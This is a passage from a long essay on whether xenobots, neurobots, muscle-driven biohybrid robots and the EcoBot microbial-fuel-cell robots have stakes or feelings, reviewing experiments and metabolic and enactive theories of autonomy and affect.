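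Classical conditioning pairs two stimuli, as Pavlov did with his dogs. To test for it in xenobots, an experimenter would vibrate the dish just before each dose of ATP, then check whether vibration alone produced the response to ATP. A control group would receive the same number of vibrations and doses at unrelated times. Without this group, a xenobot that had only become more excitable after repeated doses would appear to have learned to associate vibration with ATP.

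In operant learning, an animal changes its behaviour because of the consequences of that behaviour. This kind of learning is the most relevant to affect, since reward and punishment work this way in animals we know feel pleasure and pain.

### Putting nerve cells into a xenobot

Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, gave xenobots nerve cells. A freshly cut animal cap forms a bowl that closes in about ten to thirty minutes, and the team placed precursors of nerve cells inside before it closed. The precursors came from other animal caps, whose cells turn into nerve tissue if they are kept apart from one another for three hours or more. The team pooled cells from about 50 embryos, let them clump together again, and put one or more clumps into each bowl.

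For comparison, the team made sham neurobots by implanting clumps of cells that had been separated for less than half an hour and had not become nerve tissue. The neurobots grew larger and more elongated than ordinary xenobots. The shams did not, so the growth of nerve tissue, rather than the added cells alone, probably caused both differences. All three kinds lived on yolk.

Stains confirmed that the precursors had become nerve cells with axons, which carry signals away from the cell, and dendrites, which receive them. Some fibres ran towards the surface, where the ciliated cells are. Another stain marked synapsin-1, a protein found on the small packets that hold the chemicals nerve cells release at synapses, their junctions with other cells. The protein marks only the sending side of a synapse, so it does not show that signals reach another cell.

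No two neurobots had the same arrangement of nerve fibres. One had 327 nerve endings and another had only 40. "We still do not understand how these neurons organize themselves," Haleh Fotowat says in Advanced Science News' *Scientists build living ‘neurobots’ that grow their own neural networks*.

To see whether the nerve cells were active, the team made some neurobots with a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does when a nerve cell fires. All the neurobots they recorded showed activity. Distant spots sometimes lit up together. They may have been connected, or this may have been chance. A rolling neurobot keeps turning its nerve cells out of focus, so the team pressed some into flat discs, but these moved less. The team therefore could not tell whether a burst of activity preceded a change of direction.

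In *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system*, a press release from Harvard's Wyss Institute, Boettner states that functional nervous systems gave the neurobots complex movement patterns. Imaging shows that the nerve cells fire, but nobody has shown that their firing steers the body. Fotowat and colleagues are more cautious and point out that nerves have not been shown to control the cilia on a tadpole's skin. Nervous control of a neurobot's cilia would therefore be a new ability.

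### More complex paths

The evidence about steering comes from 30-minute films of 46 neurobots and 48 ordinary xenobots. The two groups did not differ significantly in distance travelled, average speed, average acceleration, or how much of the dish they covered. The neurobots had a higher minimum speed, meaning that they stopped less often. Their paths were also more complex by one measure.

Suppose a body swims in a circle of radius r and completes f turns a second. Its position after t seconds is

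x = r·cos(2πft), y = r·sin(2πft)

A standard calculation, the power spectrum, finds the frequencies at which x and y vary most strongly. For this circle both spectra have one peak, at f, so the complexity index is 1. Now let the centre of the circle move around a larger circle of radius s, at g turns a second:

x = r·cos(2πft) + s·cos(2πgt)

and similarly for y. The path now looks like a pattern drawn with a Spirograph. If the body completes a small circle every 20 seconds and a large one every 200, the peaks are at 0.05 and 0.005 hertz, and the index is 2. A body that doesn't move scores 0.

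The neurobots scored higher on average, with a p-value of 0.039, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4 per cent of the time if the two groups did not really differ. But the team compared the groups on at least six measures of movement. If there were no real differences and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would fall below the usual limit of 0.05 is

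1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the result is still weaker than it looks. Part of the difference may also come from bodies that never moved, since six of the 48 ordinary xenobots scored 0, compared with one neurobot.

Even if the increase in complexity is real, it may not come from nerve signals. Sham neurobots also had more complex paths than ordinary xenobots, though not significantly so, and Fotowat and colleagues conclude that something other than nerve signalling is at least partly responsible. Neurobots with more nerve tissue did not reliably have more complex paths, but they tended to have fewer ciliated cells for their size. A different arrangement of cilia can change a path by itself, as it does in anthrobots, which have no neurons.

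### The seizure drug

The most direct test of whether the nerve cells affect movement used the drug pentylenetetrazole. It causes seizures in animals by blocking receptors for GABA, the main chemical that reduces nerve cell activity in the adult brain. The team filmed 16 neurobots and 16 ordinary xenobots three times in normal fluid, moving them to a new dish each time, and then once in the drug. They compared each body's complexity index in the drug with its average in normal fluid.

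The index fell in 14 of the 16 ordinary xenobots. Fotowat and colleagues write that it rose in most of the neurobots, although one of their captions describes a rise and a fall as equally likely. The neurobots' average did not change significantly, but it differed significantly from that of the ordinary xenobots. In a further 16 bodies that went through a fourth dish of normal fluid instead of the drug, the team found no such difference. (The p-value printed for this control, 0.01, contradicts the finding and is probably a misprint.)

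The test shows that implanting nerve tissue changes how the body responds to the drug, but not that nerve cells cause the change. The ordinary xenobots responded strongly without nerve cells, perhaps because the drug acts on their mucus cells, which have GABA receptors. Some genes typical of frog skin, including one for mucus, were much less active in neurobots, so their skin may have been less sensitive. The drug test did not include shams, which would have helped to settle this. Four of the 16 neurobots had grown up in zolmitriptan, a drug that the team used to increase nerve growth, and three of those four were among the bodies whose index rose.

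As a better test, Fotowat and colleagues propose making the nerve cells sensitive to light, switching them on, and watching whether the flow of tiny beads past the cilia changes.

In the 1930s, psychiatrists used the drug, under the name Metrazol, to induce convulsions as a treatment, and many patients described terror in the moments before the seizure. Their reports don't show that a neurobot feels terror when its path becomes more complicated, because the patients had whole brains for the drug to act on and could say what they felt. The experiment measured only the neurobots' paths, and a change in path could be pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

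### Genes for seeing

Gene activity in the neurobots differed greatly from that in ordinary xenobots, with 6,774 genes significantly more active and 3,578 less active. As expected, many of the more active genes help build nerve cells and synapses. They include genes for receptors of dopamine and serotonin, chemicals that people associate with pleasure and mood. A serotonin receptor is poor evidence of mood, however, because serotonin has other effects, such as making the cilia on a tadpole's skin beat faster when neighbouring skin cells release it. Another of the more active genes encodes a form of CaMKII, the enzyme that *Stentor* uses.

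The neurobots also had raised activity in a large group of genes for vision, including those for the eye's light-sensitive proteins. Leonid Moroz, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the work, told The Scientist, in *Neurobots*, that this surprised him. It may be because the retina develops as an outgrowth of the embryo's brain, so tissue that has begun to turn into brain might also switch on some of the genes for an eye.

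Activity in eye-related genes does not show that neurobots have working eyes. Fotowat and colleagues did not check whether the cells make the corresponding proteins, and they have yet to test whether neurobots respond to light. Turning towards a lamp would show that a neurobot detects light, as many single-celled algae do, but not that it finds the light pleasant.

### How researchers look for pain in animals

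Biologists who study whether animals feel pain face a similar problem, because almost every animal pulls away from harm and a simple reflex can produce that response. They have developed tests that an animal with only simple reflexes should fail. Fotowat and colleagues ran none of the four tests described below, and none of the four appears in the abstract of the memory preprint or in the earlier xenobot and anthrobot experiments.

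One of these tests checks whether an animal trades one need against another. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells, and crabs in a type of shell they liked less were more likely to leave it. The response depended on what the crab would lose by leaving, and some researchers suggest that animals use feeling as a common scale for comparing such different things. However, bacteria exposed to both attractive and repellent chemicals also swim according to the balance of the two. A xenobot is difficult to test this way because it doesn't eat and has no known preference that an experimenter could set against a harm. The muscle-driven ray is even harder to test because a person steers it.

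One test of learned avoidance is whether an animal keeps away from a place it associates with harm, even after the harm has stopped. Robyn Crook injected dilute acid into the arms of octopuses and kept them in a chamber they had preferred. They later avoided it, unlike octopuses injected with salt water. A reflex cannot explain this, because nothing in the chamber was hurting them when they saw it again. But James Grau found that rats whose spinal cords had been cut, so that no signal from the legs could reach the brain, learned to hold up a leg when lowering it brought a shock. People with a completely cut spinal cord report no pain from a pinprick to the leg, so some learned avoidance can apparently happen without felt pain. The closest equivalent in a single cell is the avoidance behaviour of *Stentor roeselii*. Under repeated irritation it bends away, contracts and finally lets go of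 its perch, but it is responding to present irritation rather than to a remembered place.

An animal that tends a wound directs its behaviour at the damaged part. In Crook's experiment, octopuses injected with acid used their beaks to strip the skin at the injection site. Such behaviour may not require feeling, however. A headless frog will still wipe acid off its skin with a hind leg. In the nineteenth century, this led the physiologist Eduard Pflüger to argue that the spinal cord is conscious, but most of his successors have explained the wiping as a reflex. The closing of a xenobot's wound is more like a graze healing than an animal tending an injury.

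Seeking pain relief is the most persuasive evidence of feeling, because an animal should seek a painkiller only if it has pain to relieve. When researchers let chickens choose between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller, lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most. No one has given xenobots or neurobots a comparable choice. Researchers did give neurobots zolmitriptan, a migraine drug, but they used it to make the neurobots' nerves grow, and the neurobots could not choose whether to take it.

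### A feasible experiment on neurobots

An experimenter could adapt the rat spinal cord experiment to neurobots by using heat as the harm. Chemical reactions in cold-blooded animals often run about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. Fotowat and colleagues kept their neurobots at 14 °C and worked with them in a laboratory at about 18 °C. A neurobot warmed from 18 °C to 28 °C would burn its yolk about twice as fast, so each hour of warmth would shorten its life by an hour or more. The heat would harm the neurobot through its own metabolism, regardless of the experimenter's aims.

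A camera and a computer would measure how tightly each neurobot normally turns. For the next hour, an infrared lamp would warm one neurobot's well whenever that neurobot turned more tightly than usual. A second neurobot would receive the same heat at the same moments, however it was swimming. The next day, the experimenter would film both without heat. If the first had learned that tight turns bring heat, it should make fewer of them than the second.

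The experiment would include neurobots, shams and ordinary xenobots. Each kind would need 16 bodies that control the heat and 16 partners, for a total of 96, about as many as Fotowat and colleagues filmed to compare movement. The experiment would have to exclude bodies that never varied their turns, because they could not learn from the heat.

| Result the next day | What it would mean |
|---|---|
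| No group changes how it turns | No sign of learning; the shape of the body may fix its path, or the nerve cells may be too immature |
| Bodies that controlled the heat and their partners change equally | The heat altered the bodies, without teaching them anything |
| Bodies of all three kinds that controlled the heat make fewer tight turns than their partners | Frog skin can learn from the consequences of its movement, without nerve cells |
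| Only neurobots that controlled the heat do so | The implanted nerve tissue lets the body learn from the consequences of its movement |

Neurobots might feel something even if they failed to learn, just as a surgical patient who is awake but paralysed by a drug can be in severe pain without moving. Biopsychists would welcome the third result, which would be strong evidence that this kind of learning doesn't need neurons.

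The last result would be the best evidence yet of registration in a construct built from cells, because something that harmed the body's chances of survival would have changed its later behavior. But a rat's isolated spinal cord can also learn from consequences, and few neuroscientists think it suffers. To show more than the spinal cord can do, the experimenter would have to find something that relieves the effects of the heat, then test whether overheated neurobots learn to seek it while unheated ones ignore it.

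## Whether the cells' stakes belong to the machine as a whole

Warming a neurobot would harm its cells, because they would use up their yolk faster. It is harder to say whether the neurobot itself would lose anything. A trailer full of sheep contains animals that will die without water, but the trailer itself doesn't need water. Defenders of the metabolic view can agree that each muscle cell in a biohybrid ray and each skin cell in a xenobot has something to lose, since each must metabolize or die. These stakes belong to the whole only if the whole and its cells maintain each other. A sheep meets this condition, because its legs carry its gut to the grass and its gut feeds its legs. The trailer doesn't, because it shelters the sheep but they do nothing to maintain it.

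An organism can also die while its cells survive. When someone cuts up a frog embryo to make a xenobot, the embryo dies but its skin cells live on. Pai and colleagues found that some of the genes active in xenobots also switch on in an animal's tissues after the animal dies. They suggest that the cells may have detected the embryo's death. A simpler explanation is that cutting the tissue activated many of these genes, since most of them concern stress, immunity and insulin, and cutting could activate stress and immune genes by itself.

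### Swimming does not feed the ray

Let E be the energy stored in a body, I the rate at which the body takes energy in, m the cost of staying alive and s the cost of moving about. Then

dE/dt = I − m − s

For a grazing sheep, I depends on s, because a sheep that never walks soon runs out of grass. A little energy spent on walking brings in much more. The ray of Park and colleagues swam in a bath with the same glucose concentration everywhere, so its I did not depend on where it went, and swimming only increased s.

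The bath also held far more sugar than the ray could use. If the ray's 0.4 milligrams of muscle burned glucose at the rate of a resting human heart, it would use about 0.6 micrograms in the 15 minutes it swam each day. One millilitre of the bath contained about 900 micrograms, enough for well over a thousand such swims. The ray would have had just as much sugar available if it had stayed still. By stirring the fluid, swimming may bring a little more oxygen to the cells, but a sheet of muscle this thin gets enough oxygen without it.

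In some other muscle-driven robots, such as Guix's swimmer with its printed spring, exercise strengthens the muscle. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, a 2025 review, counts this as a kind of self-healing. The robot's activity does feed back on its tissue, but the muscle can grow only if the fluid supplies the protein to build it. A stronger muscle also needs more food, and its extra strength does not help it get any.

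Dependence between the ray's parts also runs only one way, whereas closure requires it to run both ways. The muscle needs the silicone body to hold it flat and turn its contractions into strokes, but it does nothing to maintain the silicone. Even the heart cells, which beat together, can die separately. When one tears open, calcium floods in and its channels to neighbouring cells close, which keeps the damage from spreading.

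### The patient on life support

A defender of the ray can point to a patient in intensive care. A ventilator breathes for her, a drip feeds her and nurses turn her to prevent bedsores. Nothing she does brings her food or oxygen, and she would die without the staff, but she plainly has something to lose. The defender argues that the ray can likewise have stakes even though it depends on other people.

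Metabolic theorists can't show that the patient has stakes by pointing out that she wants to live, because they aim to explain wanting in terms of stakes. Her stakes don't depend on her chance of recovery either. Some polio survivors spent decades in an iron lung, and they had as much to lose in the last year as in the first.

A better answer uses the definition of autonomy in López-Díaz and Gershenson's *A Matter of Time* (2026): "internal regeneration of constitutive constraints under material openness". Constraints are parts such as enzymes, membranes and blood vessels. A system can get all its matter and energy from outside and still be autonomous if it rebuilds these parts itself.

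López-Díaz and Gershenson's definition fits the hospital patient well, though they do not discuss such cases. The drip supplies sugar and amino acids. The patient's liver turns some of the amino acids into blood proteins, her bone marrow makes about two million red blood cells a second, and her heart pumps both to organs that need them. The ventilator does the work of one set of muscles in a network that otherwise maintains itself. Her brain would soon suffer if her liver failed, whereas the cells in one of the ray's fins would live on as before if someone cut off the other, as long as the fluid stayed fresh.

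A donor heart on its way to a transplant is more like the ray. Some surgical teams transport the heart in a machine that keeps it beating by pumping warm, oxygenated blood through it. If the pump fails, the cells die. A metabolic theorist can say that the cells, and perhaps the heart, have stakes without saying that the machine does.

The life-support reply still shows that being fed by others is not what disqualifies the ray. But it also creates a difficulty for metabolic views, because doctors can replace one organ after another. A patient who depends on a ventilator, a dialysis machine, an artificial heart and a drip that bypasses her gut does much less of her own upkeep, but she doesn't seem to have less at stake. The theorist could say that she still passes because her remaining tissues maintain one another, and that closure comes in degrees while stakes do not. The theorist would then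 need to say how much closure is enough, and none of the definitions specifies an amount.

### A xenobot living on yolk

A xenobot in plain salt water has no income at all. Its I is zero, so its store of energy falls whatever it does, and it lasts for

T = E₀ / (m + s)

where E₀ is the energy in its yolk at the start. Swimming appears only in the denominator. Suppose that a xenobot lives for ten days and spends a tenth of its energy on beating its cilia. If the cilia stopped and nothing else changed, it would live for about 11.1 days. The true cost of the cilia is unknown, but no positive cost could make swimming lengthen its life. The cilia may help in another way, by stirring the water and bringing oxygen to the surface. They would do this equally well if the xenobot were stuck to the dish.

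Healing is different because it protects all of a xenobot's cells. *AI-Driven Control Strategies* reports that Blackiston's team cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. Nearby cells moved towards the wound, the edges drew together, and within 15 minutes the body was round again. None of the xenobots died. Frog skin has tight seals between the cells of its outer layer, which separate the fluid inside from the water outside. A cut breaks this barrier, and the cells restore it by sealing the wound, which is what closure requires. The silicone ray has no comparable process.

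The cells may also replace one another. Pai and colleagues found raised activity in genes for both cell division and cell death, and take this as a sign that xenobots lose and replace cells faster than embryos do. But gene activity is indirect evidence. Counting dividing and dying cells over several days would show whether they do.

But the cells don't depend on the body as completely as a liver depends on a heart. Each carries its own yolk, and the loose cells in the replication experiments survived long enough for swimming xenobots to push them into piles. If a xenobot broke up into single cells, the body would be gone before all the cells had died. So the whole has its own existence to lose, as the embryo did, and its cells might survive that loss.

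### One body or a pile of cells

A xenobot's unity is harder to judge. It forms its own boundary by growing a skin. But Joshua Bongard, in his part of *Biological Robots*, writes that during replication there are only smaller and larger piles of frog cells, some of which move more than others. On this description, there is no moment at which a pile becomes a body. That alone doesn't show that a finished xenobot lacks unity, because it is also hard to say exactly when an embryo becomes one animal.

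In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), Michael Levin proposes a way that many cells could come to share stress. He suggests that a stressed cell releases molecules that its neighbours also use as their own stress signals. If such a molecule enters a neighbour through the channels between them, nothing marks it as coming from elsewhere, so the neighbour responds as it would to its own stress. One cell's stress thus spreads to many, and they all change what they are doing until it eases.

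Levin calls the signals "unpleasant" to the neighbouring cells. If he means that literally, he assumes that cells have affect, which is what a metabolic theorist has to establish. But the mechanism can be described without that word, and it would give a xenobot more unity than a heap of cells that stick together. To test it, an experimenter could injure one side of a xenobot and record calcium on the far side, then repeat this with a drug that blocks the channels. If the far side responded only when the channels were open, the injury would have affected the body through a signal that its cells share.

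It is also uncertain whether xenobots regulate their own survival. Their cells have raised activity in genes for making glucose from other substances and for using ketones, which are fuels made from fat. Embryos reportedly don't make glucose this way. Pai and colleagues point out that most of a frog egg's yolk lies in the half that xenobot builders don't use, so xenobots may be short of fuel and have to use it differently. If the cells change their chemistry because yolk is low, that is regulation in the sense that matters to metabolic views. But the team measured gene activity at only one age. A better test would compare xenobots with and without added glucose at several ages. If the change is a response to shortage, it should strengthen as the yolk runs down and weaken with added glucose.

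Even then, each cell might only be maintaining its own supply. The vibration experiment is still the only good evidence that xenobots change how they swim in response to anything, and nothing is known to make them swim away from danger.

### What nutrient medium changes

In a nutrient medium, I is greater than zero, and xenobots can live for months. They take in new matter as well as using up what they inherited, so they meet the demand for turnover much more fully. The connection between swimming and feeding does not change, because the food is everywhere in the fluid, as it was for the ray, and a motionless xenobot absorbs about as much as a moving one.

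The medium makes the xenobot more dependent on people, who have to keep supplying it. Levin reassures readers that xenobots are safe partly because they depend on people to make them, live only in very specific environments and decay quickly. In the same essay, Sam Kriegman calls xenobots autonomous because they maintain their structure without human help. These remarks are compatible because a body can repair itself and still need someone to provide the conditions in which it does so, as the intensive care patient does.

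A more interesting test would distribute food unevenly. An experimenter could put a pellet of gel that slowly leaks glucose in one corner of a large dish of salt water. Xenobots that happened to swim there would presumably live longer, but only by luck. If hungry xenobots stayed near the pellet longer than well-fed ones did, their movement would depend on their own condition as well as affect their energy supply. There would then be a clear case that the xenobot regulates itself.

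The results so far, with the homeostat for comparison, are as follows. Registration, the condition closest to feeling, is left out here.

| Condition | Muscle-driven ray | Xenobot | Homeostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Only the muscle passes; nothing renews the silicone or gold | Passes, with yolk as the source in salt water and the fluid as the source in nutrient medium | Fails; only electricity passes through it |
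| Closure | Fails as a whole; the muscle needs the silicone but does not maintain it | Passes in part; the cells maintain a barrier that protects them, but can live apart for a time | Fails; no part makes or repairs another |
| Precariousness | Only the muscle passes; the same body could take a new set of cells | Passes; without the cells' activity no body remains | Fails; its parts outlast its activity |
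| Regulation | Fails as a whole; each cell controls its own chemistry, but a person steers | Uncertain; it closes wounds and may change fuels, but is not known to avoid harm | Passes in form only; its survival doesn't depend on the angle it corrects |
| Unity | Passes weakly; the cells share a rhythm, but the builders chose the outline | Passes loosely; it grows its own skin, but can be hard to tell from a pile of cells | Fails; its user decides what belongs to it |

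A strict theorist would say that the ray's cells have stakes but the ray as a whole does not. The case that the xenobot has stakes as a whole is stronger, though it is weakest on regulation. Swimming is the behaviour that most makes the xenobot look like an animal, but it does not strengthen this case.

### Robots that feed microbes

Engineers in Bristol built robots with the opposite combination. Their actions bring in energy, but no part of the machine renews itself. The robots run on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria live on an electrode in a chamber without oxygen. As the bacteria break down food, they pass electrons to the electrode. The electrons flow through a wire, where they can do electrical work, to a second electrode exposed to air. There they combine with oxygen and with hydrogen ions that have crossed a membrane. The bacteria use some of the energy for their own growth.

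The review *Microbial fuel cells* reports that EcoBot-I ran on glucose, stored the charge in capacitors and released it in bursts that moved the robot towards light. EcoBot-II, which it dates to 2005, could run on dead flies. In *EcoBot-II*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues call the arrangement "a primitive form of artificial symbiosis". People had to feed both robots, so neither secured its own energy.

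In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) describe a robot that moved to a dispenser, collected partly treated sewage and water, passed this through 48 small fuel cells and expelled the waste. According to Scientific American, expelling the waste kept the microbes in the fuel cells from poisoning themselves. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that the robot moved very slowly and used only about one per cent of the chemical energy in its food. A gram of sugar holds about 16,000 joules, so at that efficiency the robot would get about 160 joules from it, which would light a one-watt lamp for less than three minutes.

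In the energy equation, EcoBot-III resembles the sheep more than the ray because its I depends on its s. If it stopped travelling to the dispenser, it would run down. Its movement also keeps its bacteria alive. They depend on the robot to bring food and remove waste, and the robot depends on them for power.

This still falls short of the closure that metabolic views require. A cow also relies on microbes, which break down grass in its stomach and release acids that the cow absorbs. The cow burns some of what it absorbs and builds its own tissue from the rest. EcoBot-III, by contrast, takes only electrons from its food, and none of the sewage becomes part of its wheels or pumps. After seven days a mechanical failure stopped the robot, and a person had to step in.

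*Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics* gives a different reason for denying that microbial fuel cells amount to a metabolism, which is that they are not spread throughout the robot's structure. But where the chemistry happens seems less important than what it produces. Human digestion also happens mostly in one place. If EcoBot-III had a single central workshop that turned sewage into new pumps, it would come much closer to having a metabolism.

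The robot also has no process that responds to wear in its parts. According to *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, few studies of artificial agents deal with bodily needs other than energy, such as the motor's condition or working temperature. A robot that seeks food when its charge is low but keeps driving with a failing bearing maintains its power supply but not the rest of its body.

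### The missing design

No construct described so far has to act to feed and repair its own muscle. A robot that had to would combine the ray's muscle with EcoBot-III's trips for food. When its fuel ran low, it would swim to food, and it would starve if it swam badly. Living tissue in a simple gut would digest the food into sugar and amino acids, and some form of circulation would carry these to the muscle. Stem cells would replace dead muscle cells.

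The nearest stated aim is in *Microbial Fuel Cell Based Thermosensor for Robotic Applications*, which describes a long-term plan for a living robot, between a mouse and a rat in size, whose biological part would produce the energy for its own maintenance. The paper itself reports only a temperature sensor. A robot built on this plan might power itself, but electricity can't replace a worn-out myosin molecule. Living muscle would also need amino acids from the robot's food.

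For a small swimmer, getting enough energy may be less of an obstacle than building the gut, the circulation and the controls. At the resting rate used above, the ray's muscle burns about 0.7 nanograms of glucose a second. At the ray's average speed of 1.85 millimetres a second, a mouth one square millimetre in area would take in 1.85 microlitres of water a second. To supply the muscle, that water would need about 0.4 milligrams of usable sugar per litre, less than a two-thousandth of the concentration in the ray's bath. A real swimmer would need several times more, since it would also use energy to swim, drag its mouth through the water and keep its gut alive.

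The best current substitute for this design would be to put the ray in fluid without glucose and have a computer release a dose only when the ray completed a lap, so that swimming fed the muscle. The arrangement would be artificial, but so is the lever that a laboratory rat presses for food, and the rat can still starve. However, a hungry rat presses more, whereas nothing in the ray would make it swim harder as its sugar ran low. The person with the push buttons would have to do that. The missing design needs a body whose own shortage changes how it moves, which is the regulation condition again.

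A machine with stakes of its own would not need to renew every part. A hermit crab lives in a shell it did not make, and a person with a steel hip has as much to lose as anyone else. If the muscle, gut and circulation maintained one another, a silicone frame could serve them as the shell serves the crab. The frame would then matter to that living system, because a torn fin would mean less food. In today's ray, a torn fin matters only to the experimenters and to the cells along the tear.

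### Four makers and their definitions

The people who built the first xenobots do not agree on what xenobots are. The published version of *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston and colleagues, includes a table of the terms each of them uses. Kriegman treats "xenobot" as another name for a reconfigurable organism. Bongard defines a xenobot as "a particular set of trajectories through frog attractor space". He pictures development as a landscape in which frog cells can settle into several stable forms, with the frog as one of these and a xenobot as a route into another. Levin calls a xenobot a proto-organism, which frog skin cells form by default when other cells stop instructing them. Blackiston accepts neither "xenobot" nor "organism" as a name for these bodies.

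The group does share a definition of "reconfigurable organism": a living system that someone has reconfigured, by hand or automatically, for a purpose chosen in advance. Despite the term, this definition leaves open whether that system is an organism, which is the point in dispute. Blackiston preferred "biological robot" in a preprint of the essay, but in the published version he prefers "biomachine" and keeps "biobot" for future designs that sense and respond to their surroundings.

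Most of these definitions concern what people do with the cells. Kriegman says that a piece of an animal becomes an artifact once someone has combined or shaped it to behave in a desired way. Blackiston counts something as a robot if people designed it, it works autonomously and it can do work that people specify. Something can meet these definitions and still have stakes. A guide dog, for example, is bred and trained to do work that people specify, but it can still go hungry. Whether a xenobot is a robot is therefore a separate question from whether it has something to lose, and only the second depends on how its cells maintain one another.

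Levin's definition is more relevant because it describes what the cells do when people leave them alone. If they form a body that keeps itself together without instructions, that body is more plausibly a whole than one that somebody carved. But his term "proto-organism" could mean that the body already has what an organism has, or that it has only the beginnings of it. Blackiston maintains that the data do not support claims that these bodies have any degree of cognition.

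### A stress test for theories of agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson avoid choosing between "organism" and "robot" by calling xenobots candidate "neomachines", meaning constructed systems that partly produce and maintain the connection between what they detect and what they do. A thermostat's manufacturer supplies that connection, along with the temperature that counts as correct, whereas a neomachine would supply some of the connection itself.

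Autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness are distinct properties, though people often conflate them. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints. It is goal-directed if it tends to preserve the conditions for its survival. It has agency if it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can change what counts as success for it. A system can have some of these without the others, so a xenobot might rank high on one and low on another.

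They regard xenobots as stress tests for this scheme, not as proof. They ask whether experiments can show the cells restoring the link between detecting and acting after a disturbance they have never encountered. Someone could test this with the vibration response. A brief chemical treatment strips the cilia from frog skin, and they grow back within hours. If stripped xenobots regained their response along with their cilia, that would show only ordinary regrowth. But if they regained it while part of the skin was still bare, by a route that intact xenobots don't use, the body would have rebuilt the connection in a new way.

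The scheme also bears on a dispute about when a many-celled body counts as an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson report that Argyris Arnellos and Alvaro Moreno require such a body to have a regulatory centre. Stuart Newman and colleagues reply that this may exclude slugs, biobots and placozoans, tiny flat animals without nerves. López-Díaz and Gershenson prefer to measure closure, anticipation and the other properties separately in the cells and in the whole body. This is sensible for agency, but it does not settle whether the cells or the whole body has the stakes. A xenobot could score as weakly autonomous while its cells score as strongly autonomous, and we would still have to decide whether weak autonomy is enough to make anything good or bad for the xenobot. The scores are so far only predictions, which López-Díaz and Gershenson offer as hypotheses to test.

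### Whether origin should matter

Seth points out that synthetic biologists only modify existing cells, which might suggest that a xenobot's stakes are borrowed from the frog. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

The five conditions concern what a system does now, not where it came from. Scientists made Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an udder cell into an egg, but she needed food just as other sheep do.

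Some philosophers, among them Ruth Millikan, hold that what a part is for depends on what such parts did for the organism's ancestors. On this view, the cilia of a xenobot are for moving fluid along the skin of a tadpole, and propelling a ball of cells is a side effect. Levin observes that evolution has never selected for a working xenobot. The body as a whole would then have no purpose of its own, although its cells would. This is the best argument for placing the stakes in the cells alone, but it explains purposes better than harm, because a salt solution strong enough to kill a xenobot is bad for it today, whatever its ancestors did.

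Seth's point matters more for interpreting a success. If a xenobot has something to lose, its builders didn't create that from lifeless material, so the result would be little evidence about whether engineers could give stakes to a machine that starts without any. If engineers someday assembled a cell from bottled chemicals and it met the five conditions, it would have as much to lose as a frog's cell. Anyone who denied this would be basing stakes on the cell's ancestry rather than its metabolism.

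## Whether being alive is enough for feeling

An unwatered houseplant has something at stake. It builds its own tissue, closes its leaf pores to save water, and dies if that isn't enough, yet few people think it feels thirsty. A xenobot could likewise have something at stake and feel nothing about it. The remaining condition, registration, requires that a body's success or failure at keeping itself going make a difference to the body as a whole. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether the body has to feel that difference.

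### From responding to feeling

Thompson sets out the argument that an enactive theorist would need in order to show that every organism feels. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A system that maintains itself, and regulates itself so as to stay alive, responds to events as good or bad for it. Enactive theorists call this sense-making.
2. Every organism is such a system.
3. Sense-making requires being motivated, with a feeling of attraction to some things and repulsion from others.
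4. So every organism feels.

Thompson accepts the first two steps and doubts the third. The third step isn't true by definition, because "responding to what is good for you" doesn't mean feeling it. We can say without contradiction that a bacterium swims towards food because food keeps it alive, and that it feels nothing. Feeling isn't needed to explain the swimming either, since biologists explain it with receptors and chemical signals.

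The argument is already weak at its first step for a xenobot, because the xenobot's clearest response is to vibration, which, as far as anyone knows, is neither good nor bad for it.

The argument may also apply too widely. Thompson points out that an immune system or an insect colony may maintain itself in the same way, yet we don't suppose that an ant colony feels anything beyond what its ants feel. A xenobot's cells each carry their own food and can live apart for a while, so the xenobot may be more like the colony than the ant.

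Thompson also considers an argument from Jonas's principle that "life can be known only by life". Physics can describe every molecule in a cell without mentioning that the cell is a single thing working to stay alive. On Jonas's account, we recognize this because we are living things ourselves, and our experience of living includes a feeling of being alive. If we must draw on that experience to recognize life, perhaps we should attribute the feeling to everything we recognize as living. Thompson admits that this is not a scientific argument and can't establish whether a particular creature feels. Xenobots add a further difficulty because the people who know them best recognize different things in them. Levin sees a proto-organism, while Blackiston sees something like a windup toy.

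### Whether only animals feel

In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson leaned towards zoopsychism, his term for the view that only animals feel. He has since given up his reasons for it and does not draw that conclusion. One reason was that a creature can feel something only if it can also form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with recognizing the feeling as one's own. A newborn with colic, for example, presumably hurts long before it can think of itself as in pain.

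Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka offer a more detailed case for zoopsychism, based on what they call unlimited associative learning. A dog with this ability could learn that a tone and a light together mean food, even if the food comes some time later. It could then learn that a new smell predicts the tone and light, and could drop the whole association when the food stopped coming. In *Living and experiencing*, they argue that this kind of learning drove the evolution of consciousness. Thompson reports that they find it in most vertebrates, in octopuses and in honey bees, but not in nematode worms. Nematodes also have neurons, so on this view having neurons is not enough for feeling.

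Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this learning ability as a sign that consciousness is present, but its absence doesn't show that consciousness is missing, so a xenobot that never learned anything could still feel. There is also no independent way to check the sign, because we need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which creatures feel, and we need to know which creatures feel to test the theory. Thompson thinks nobody has escaped this circle.

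In his book *Metazoa*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote that when he looks at what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture." Thompson replies that he has no trouble seeing feeling there, and that his perception of life changed when the biologist Lynn Margulis showed him her films of microbes. Thompson thinks neither biopsychism nor zoopsychism has been established.

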